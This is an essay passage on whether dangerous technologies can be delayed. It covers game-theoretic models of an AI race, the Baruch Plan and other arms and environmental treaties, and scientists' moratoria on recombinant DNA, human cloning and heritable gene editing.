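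Leaders' decisions about delay depend on how they compare extinction with defeat, and on whether they have considered extinction at all. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the risk that humanity loses control of AI is less familiar than the other dangers of a race. Leaders who overlook it will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is really a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma".

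Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a pause would serve a state's own interest, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that both states race when losing control of AI would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. More doubt about whether superintelligence is possible lowers these limits to about 0.8 and 2.2.

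The formulas can't show how bad a particular government thinks losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more worried, citing opinion polls, a summit and new safety institutes. These are weak evidence, since a government can set up an institute and keep racing. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

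Grace also argues that safety work can be in an actor's own interest even when its rival is racing. In one of her spreadsheet examples, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. If the rival benefits from half of the actor's safety work, the actor's best choice is to spend everything on safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, and this result depends on the rival using the research.

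Her other evidence is that people leave many valuable technologies undeveloped without a world treaty. Countries barely pursue human cloning, for example. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that people don't always develop a technology just because it could be profitable. They are weaker evidence about military rivals, because no country risked conquest by falling behind in cloning or strep vaccines.

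### How far competition decides

Some writers have argued that technology follows its own course and people go along with it, a view called technological determinism. Its critics, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions and found people with competing ideas, many of which led nowhere. The bicycle, for example, could have ended up looking different. They argue that people who call a technology inevitable are avoiding responsibility for building it.

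Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to combine the two views in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts that a new technology only opens a door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." People can choose how to live until a neighbour gains enough wealth or power from a technology to make their choice unsustainable. Historians will therefore see mostly free choice when they study a few years of decisions, and mostly the effects of competition when they study centuries.

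Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. He says they brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and kept this up for about 200 years until people forgot how to make them. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. When asked whether he would bring his ships again the next year, he said he would bring more. Japan overthrew its old order within about 15 years and then industrialised quickly. Dafoe probably overstates how much the Japanese forgot, since many of them still owned matchlock guns in 1853, but they couldn't match Perry's cannon.

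Japan is evidence for premise 3, because foreigners decided when its delay would end. Yet the delay lasted two centuries, largely because the sea made Japan hard to invade. A leading AI company is protected only by its lead, which may last a few months. Dafoe also thinks inventions become likely once their ingredients are cheap. When computing power is cheap enough, any doctoral student can try the experiments that one laboratory has given up.

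Dafoe doesn't conclude that people are powerless. He says that military competition is much weaker than it used to be, and that a world able to coordinate could limit AI to safe uses even if researchers had solved only 90 percent of the alignment problem. Dafoe's employer is one of the competitors and may find it convenient to believe that competition leaves little choice, but he developed the argument as an academic in the early 2010s.

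### A leader's example

The company in front has the most room to slow down, and it might hope that others would follow. In a stag hunt, a rival that had thought the leader only 40 percent likely to wait might decide to wait too after seeing the leader stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would keep going and get a payoff of 5 instead of 2.

Fudenberg and Koh work out when a leader's slowdown succeeds. In their model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and safety research advances at a fraction g of top development speed. If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start out equal can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these limits, the firms may end up either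 racing or slowing down together.

In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up does well if the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. Finding out what the rival will do could be worth much more than that loss. But these firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, so a risk small enough for them to race could still be appalling for everyone else.

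A leader's restraint can also fail when the rival is far behind, because racing gives the rival a rare chance to overtake. Suppose that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state would win nine times out of ten if both states took equal care. The leader would pause, even if its rival kept racing, once losing control was about as bad as winning was good. The weaker state would keep racing against a paused leader until losing control was 3.7 times as bad as winning was good.

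*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so choosing the safe option could have some influence on the other side. But participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may behave differently from people in a simplified game, though they also dislike falling behind.

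### How to tell which game it is

Companies' statements are poor evidence of which game they are in. Several AI companies have said they would slow down if others did, but a company could sincerely say this in either game, because in both it prefers everyone slowing down (4) to no one slowing down (2). Agreeing to inspections and penalties proves little for the same reason.

A country or company may go ahead even when it knows the others have stopped, if it thinks nobody can catch it. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, even though the United States had already given up its own. Soviet leaders apparently saw more advantage in going ahead alone than in waiting.

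Nobody has yet seen leading AI developers in that position. A short pause with inspections would provide some evidence, especially if whistleblowers or later disclosures revealed what companies had done where inspectors couldn't look. Internal records could also show how dangerous a company's leaders privately thought the technology was, how much they expected to lose by coming second, and how quickly they thought rivals would notice a breach.

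Records could also distinguish rivalry from the unilateralist's curse. If the fastest developer sincerely believes the danger is small, sharing evidence might slow it down. If it agrees with its rivals about the danger and is speeding up only because they are, it needs proof that they have stopped before it will slow down. A developer that would go ahead even with that proof will stop only if someone can penalise it.

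## What existing treaties and international bodies can decide

On paper, the United Nations Security Council has the right to penalise a developer that won't stop otherwise. Every country that joins the UN promises to carry out the Council's decisions, and once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise war. It can also make rules for the whole world, as it did in 2004 when it required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, whether or not the state had signed a treaty on those weapons. It could order the delay of a dangerous technology in the same way.

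An order from the UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. Several of these countries are also among the most likely to develop a powerful new weapon first. The Council could probably act against something like Bostrom's "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that individuals could make, because every government would want to keep them from its own citizens. But a permanent member could veto any order against a technology it wanted for itself.

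Having the right to decide does not give the Council an aim either. In November 2026 it held a high-level, non-binding debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, told the Council that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC 2026).

No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, and each of the 193 members has one vote, but on most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations. In March 2005 it called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain, which allowed researchers to clone embryos for medical work, replied that the declaration did not bind it and continued to allow the research. The Assembly can also set up bodies to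 study a technology, as it has done for AI, but it can't give them powers over states that it doesn't have itself.

Governments that want binding rules usually write a treaty, which binds only the states that agree to it. No world parliament can overrule those that refuse. This need for consent protects small countries from larger ones that might otherwise sign away their rights, but it also lets the country most eager to go ahead with a dangerous technology stay out. Most arms treaties also let members leave, often at a few months' notice.

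### The plan to own the world's uranium

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed giving them up to an international authority. No government has come closer to creating a body that could decide about a dangerous technology for everyone.

The General Assembly had set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission that January to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Dean Acheson of the State Department led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The other members were three men from industry and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the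 board's plan in March.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the text published by Atomic Archive, rejected a ban on bombs enforced only by inspectors. Nuclear power requires much the same materials and plants as bombs, so inspectors would have had to work out what each government intended. The report argues that a ban resting on good faith and policing alone would encourage "surreptitious evasions", because the countries running the plants would still be rivals.

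The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, and would run the mines, the refineries and any plant that made material suitable for bombs. Countries and companies could operate safer reactors under its licence, using fuel that had been "denatured" to make it harder to turn into a weapon. Inspection would be much simpler because any uranium mine that did not belong to the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would only have to find the mine, not work out what its owner intended.

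The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff could recognise a new danger. It would spread its plants among many countries in what the consultants called a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could seize theirs and nobody would be far ahead. The consultants were wrong to think that such fuel could be made permanently useless for bombs, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, but they did not rely on this alone.

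The report did not explain how to punish a country that broke the rules. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that Lilienthal admitted the report's plan was only a warning device, and that he and Acheson argued absolute security was unattainable. A warning would give the other countries time to react, and they would then have to decide for themselves whether to go to war.

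President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch disliked being a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed it. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that its members were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

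### The Soviet answer and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect, which then meant that the United States would disarm. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Two committees would then work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to ensure compliance.

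The Soviet position later softened slightly. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow in October that it seemed to oppose any kind of checking. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But these bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

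The main dispute was over who would give something up first. Under the American plan, the authority would take control in stages, beginning with a survey of the world's raw materials, and the United States would keep its bombs until safeguards were working. Baruch never set a date. The Soviets feared that the Americans would change their minds after seeing Soviet mines and laboratories, while the Americans feared destroying their bombs and then finding that the Soviet Union was building some. The delegates also could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. A technical committee reported that autumn that it saw no scientific reason why effective control should be impossible.

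At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. In March 1947 the Council sent it back to the commission. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

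### Why the plan failed

Stalin would probably have refused any version. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

The American records suggest Stalin was right about Truman. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Many officials also saw no need to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and lacked the industry to exploit it quickly. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up hope of agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda.

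Some critics at the time blamed Baruch. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only cards were two secrets: how far its scientists had got and how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Wallace, Acheson and others also thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the other countries could go to war with it whatever the Council's voting rules were.

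Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better negotiator would have succeeded. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets to bomb, and better drafting could not have solved that problem. They think agreement would have required a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 and been replaced by more accommodating successors, or one where the two countries were equally strong.

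This seems right, but a failure with so many causes doesn't show how much each one mattered. It also doesn't show how well the authority would have worked, since nobody ever built it. The clearest lesson is that an authority able to overrule the great powers can begin only with their agreement. The veto that Baruch wanted to abolish was enough to keep his plan from being adopted.

### What inspectors achieved instead

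The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, was a much weaker body that supported what Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls "partial measures". The most important was the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them and promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for help with nuclear power, and accepted inspections.

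Governments declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where it is. IAEA inspectors measure the material, seal it, monitor it with cameras, and check whether any is missing. For decades they mostly visited declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. After this failure, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country chooses whether to accept it.

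In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't account for all of the difference, because the United States also protected many allies that might otherwise have built nuclear weapons, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying. But the treaty's inspections gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were holding back too.

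The treaty also has clear limits. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons. North Korea joined, fell out with the inspectors over missing plutonium, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. In Iran's case, the inspectors could report a breach, but individual governments decided what to do about it. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined in nine days later.

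The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a fairly clear aim and good means of checking compliance, but its enforcement is unreliable and it has no right to decide for countries that haven't joined. It also didn't delay the technology for the countries that already had nuclear weapons, which built tens of thousands more warheads after signing. One of its clauses is still a useful model for a delay. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the members had to meet and decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or permanently. In 1995 they made it permanent.

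### A ban that nobody checks

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows no member to have the weapons it covers. It prohibits germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, but its secret biological weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many foreign scientists believed them. The West learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when a senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The Soviet Union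 had broken the convention for most of two decades without any other member being able to prove it.

Checking for biological weapons would have been harder than checking for nuclear weapons. A government needs no rare metal to grow anthrax, and a vaccine factory can also make germs for weapons, then quickly clean its tanks. Nevertheless, from 1995 negotiators worked on an agreement that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and let inspectors visit them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose company secrets and research on defences against germs. The talks collapsed, and the review conference that December ended without agreement.

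This is a milder form of the problem of 1946, since inspectors who see enough to reassure one side may see too much for the other. The Americans' concern about cheats was reasonable, but even a modest chance of detection would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to run, and the members got nothing in place of the inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sends inspectors into chemical factories, which also have trade secrets. By 2023 these inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that the convention's members had declared.

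### Blinding lasers and the ozone layer

Governments once banned a new weapon before any army had used it widely. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several countries were developing lasers to permanently blind enemy soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995. Sweden had raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye doctors and military experts to describe what such a weapon would do. In October 1995, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed to a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States, which had opposed a ban until that year, cancelled its own weapon the same month.

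This protocol has no inspections, yet countries seem to have complied with it. Their armies gave up very little. They could keep all their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can blind people by accident. Blinding soldiers also seldom wins a battle that ordinary weapons would not, so no army had to fear defeat if the other side cheated. The ban is good evidence that governments can act before a harm occurs, but weak evidence that they would do so for a technology that might decide a war.

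The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It has come closer than any other treaty to supplying all three missing things. Its members share a measurable aim. They have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote one another. Speeding up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers takes a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. Members have always reached agreement without a vote, but the prospect of being outvoted gives a government reason to compromise. Limits on a new chemical bind only the countries that consent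 to them, and a country can leave the treaty.

The protocol's founders gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and rich members paid poor ones to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined. Cheating can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

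All this was much easier than delaying a weapon would be. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could also sell the substitutes. The chemicals were no use for conquering a neighbour. A country that cheated did only a little damage, so the others had time to notice and respond. The protocol is also meant to end the chemicals' use permanently, so its members never had to decide when to allow them back, as they would at the end of a delay.

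### Cooling the planet without permission

Solar geoengineering would be harder for these institutions to handle. The best-known method is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions sometimes do. Published estimates put the cost of starting at a few billion dollars a year, which dozens of countries could afford. The effects would be worldwide and might include changes to the rains that distant farmers depend on. If the spraying stopped suddenly after some decades, the warming it had offset would return within years.

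A country suffering from deadly heat could start spraying the stratosphere on its own, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that the most optimistic of the countries able to do this would go ahead. Checking compliance, which usually gives arms negotiators the most trouble, would be fairly easy because nobody could hide a fleet of spraying aircraft for long.

Governments have not agreed on an aim for geoengineering, and no international body is entitled to decide. A hot country and a cold one may want different temperatures, and some people oppose even research because they think it will weaken efforts to cut emissions. A treaty from the 1970s forbids changing the environment as an act of war but does not forbid doing so to help people. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed that no large-scale geoengineering should take place until there was enough scientific evidence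 to justify it. This comes close to a worldwide moratorium, but the agreement is not binding and the United States has never joined the convention.

At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed only that a group of experts study solar geoengineering. Some governments wanted a commitment not to use the technology, others resisted any step towards restricting it, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. Two years earlier, an American start-up had released a couple of balloons over Mexico without asking anyone. They contained sulphur dioxide, but far too little to affect the climate. The Mexican government then announced a ban, which it could do because the balloons were launched from its territory, but no country could ban launches from another country's territory.

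### One night in Geneva

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which banned blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty by 2026. The members instead gave a group of experts ten days of meetings a year and required it to adopt its report by consensus. Stop Killer Robots complained about this decision in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

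Countries met in November 2026 to decide what to do next about AI weapons. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal over the following days. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposal became a plan for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions that night to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning the draft no longer included a promise of a treaty, but it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were removed by half past three.

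Members of a UN arms conference on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia maintained that the existing laws of war were enough, while the United States preferred voluntary rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

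The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision. Small states seldom hold out alone, so the rule mainly gives a veto to countries that can bear the embarrassment of doing so. The rule did not prevent the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because no major power badly wanted the weapon. Today several major powers want autonomous weapons. Armies already use them, as the ICRC warned before the conference in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), so a ban on developing them becomes less useful with every year of talks.

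Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines and cluster bombs, without waiting for the great powers. After an earlier conference failed in 2021, UNA-UK, a British group that campaigns for the UN, urged governments to learn from those two treaties. The 1997 landmine treaty did a lot of good even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, as members destroyed their stocks and cleared old minefields. But in 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states no longer felt safe and gave notice that they were leaving.

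### Whether a patchwork could do the same work

The world may not need the kind of body premise 4 is about, one that can decide for every country. No single office runs the world economy or international air travel, and both mostly function. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share forests, fisheries and water, found that many overlapping authorities often manage them better than a single one. On this view, the world needs enough treaties, export controls, national laws, inspections and alliances that at least one of them will obstruct a dangerous project. A veto in one institution then matters less, because governments can act through another.

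Nuclear weapons are the best case for this view. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments built a patchwork of agreements and export controls over several decades. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, by a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, made with the help of a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters of nuclear equipment began to coordinate what they would sell. This let a few governments slow other countries' access to the technology without their consent. They did not fully succeed, since the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

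Export controls work on countries that are behind, but the halt in nuclear testing is more impressive because it restrained the leaders. A treaty banning all tests has existed since 1996 but has never come into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Most nuclear powers stopped testing anyway, by separate declarations, with no central body to impose a moratorium. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. The leading powers gave up less than it might seem, because they had already learned a great deal from some two thousand tests and could simulate new ones on computers.

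The patchwork of rules on biology includes export controls, national laws and the Security Council's 2004 order about private groups. Each may stop a careless supplier or an amateur, but none gives anyone the right to search a government laboratory in another country. Adding more measures like these would not close that gap.

A patchwork of treaties works best when partial success is worth having. Nine nuclear powers are less dangerous than twenty-five, every tonne of ozone-depleting gas kept out of the air helps the ozone layer, and clearing a minefield makes it safe even if Russia stays outside the mine ban. A patchwork works much worse when a single holdout can cause the harm. If 190 countries renounced solar geoengineering and one began it, all of them would be affected. A germ that spread around the world from one laboratory would also reach countries that had renounced such research.

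Overlapping bodies can also obstruct one another. A government that does not want a treaty can insist that it be discussed in the forum where that government has a veto, as Russia has done with autonomous weapons. Overlap could make a delay harder to end, too. If one agreement lapsed while three others continued, nobody would have the authority to declare the technology safe enough, and each country would be tempted to follow whichever rules allowed it to start.

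Patchworks of treaties also take a long time to build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after two chemists warned about the ozone layer. Even the ban on blinding lasers, which required armies to give up almost nothing, came nine years after Sweden first called for it.

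## Research that scientists agreed to postpone

In July 1974, eleven American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone could tell, everyone did, though no treaty required it and the biologists had no power to punish anyone. People who think the world can delay a technology often cite this case first. Biologists have since tried several times to arrange similar postponements, with mixed success.

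### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried about where Berg's molecules might end up. Laboratories usually copy DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a laboratory worker might pick up bacteria carrying tumour genes. Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

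By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg for help.

In the letter that followed, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer only two types of experiment: giving bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. Researchers could still join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, though the letter urged them to think carefully first. The pause would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to keep the molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues also asked for a government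 advisory committee and an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk."

Nobody could compel a scientist in Paris or Tokyo to comply, but in the United States the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of this research and could withdraw its funding. Cohen also controlled a ring of DNA that many laboratories wanted, and he sent it only to people who promised not to use it in dangerous experiments. He and Boyer had signed the letter even though they were leading the field and had a great deal to lose by waiting.

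The National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. This is true only of open science, because the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was adopting the same techniques.

In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives their main principle, that precautions should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. In July 1976, the NIH turned this into detailed guidelines that assigned each type of experiment a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological protection. At the middle biological level,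 researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Scientists learned little during those seven months about whether the hazard was real. Their most useful new idea was to use weakened bacteria, which would make an accident less harmful whether or not the fears were justified. They learned most about the hazard afterwards, by running the experiments at a controlled pace under the guidelines. Within a few years they had found that the danger was minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

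In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the episode a remarkable success, though they think the fears were greatly overstated. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it. At an Asilomar meeting held before the letter, Francis Black of Yale said that anyone who believed in the mission of controlling cancer should "accept some risk," according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He feared that safety measures would use up grant money and slow the research. But nobody could have known in 1974 that the danger was small, and seven months was a short time to wait as a precaution.

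The temptation to break the rules grew once money was involved. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to make human insulin in bacteria. In early 1977, a university team in San Francisco cloned an insulin gene using a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team later said it had destroyed the cloned gene and started again. Imperiale and Casadevall note that companies without NIH grants followed the guidelines voluntarily, so the rules mostly held even then. By that time, though, researchers only had to take precautions, not stop their work.

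### Cloning people

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. His bioethics commission then proposed a legal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed the ban, which would have been a delay in the strict sense because lawmakers would have had to decide again. Many other governments banned reproductive cloning with no end date. Britain, for example, made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb.

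Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on a world treaty to ban it. France and Germany proposed one at the UN in 2001. The United States and others refused to ban only reproductive cloning, because they also wanted to stop researchers from cloning embryos for medical work. The governments that allowed this work would not give it up, and the talks ended in 2005 with only a non-binding declaration, passed on a divided vote.

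Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never let independent scientists test her. The technique has since improved. Companies clone pet dogs and polo ponies, and scientists in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, so someone could probably attempt to clone a human today.

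Bans on human cloning have lasted almost thirty years, but they have been under little pressure, because few people have much reason to clone a human. Most couples who want a child have other options, and cloned animals often die young or before birth. A country gains no advantage over its neighbours by cloning its citizens.

### Heritable gene editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child's descendants can inherit the change. CRISPR, a tool that scientists developed from 2012 onwards, made such editing cheap and fairly easy. *Trust in Science* compares what followed with the 1970s, since in both periods informal talks among scientists led to a published call for restraint and then to a large conference. Berg and his fellow signatory David Baltimore took part both times.

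The American, British and Chinese academies hosted the conference in Washington in December 2015. The organisers declared that it would be "irresponsible" to use heritable editing to make a baby until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. The statement set no time limit and named nobody to judge whether society agreed. It was not binding, though many countries already had laws against the practice.

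In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics can prevent a father from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to medical risk for little benefit. Some American scientists had known about his plans and not stopped him. He apparently expected admiration, but scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child had been born by then.

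In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, Berg among them, called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. Each country would promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that it could permit a particular use, but only after giving public notice and consulting other countries. Some prominent scientists disliked the word "moratorium" and feared that a formal ban would be hard to lift. Governments did not adopt the plan. In May 2025 three organisations from the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year an American start-up announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on heritable editing. The company said it would not make a baby until the method was safe.

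Since He's experiment, nobody has credibly reported another edited child. But the public learned about the first edited children because a journalist found the trial's registration and He Jiankui wanted the world to know. A clinic that quietly sold embryo editing to rich parents would be much harder to catch, so the absence of reports is only moderate evidence that the restraint has continued.

### Making viruses more dangerous

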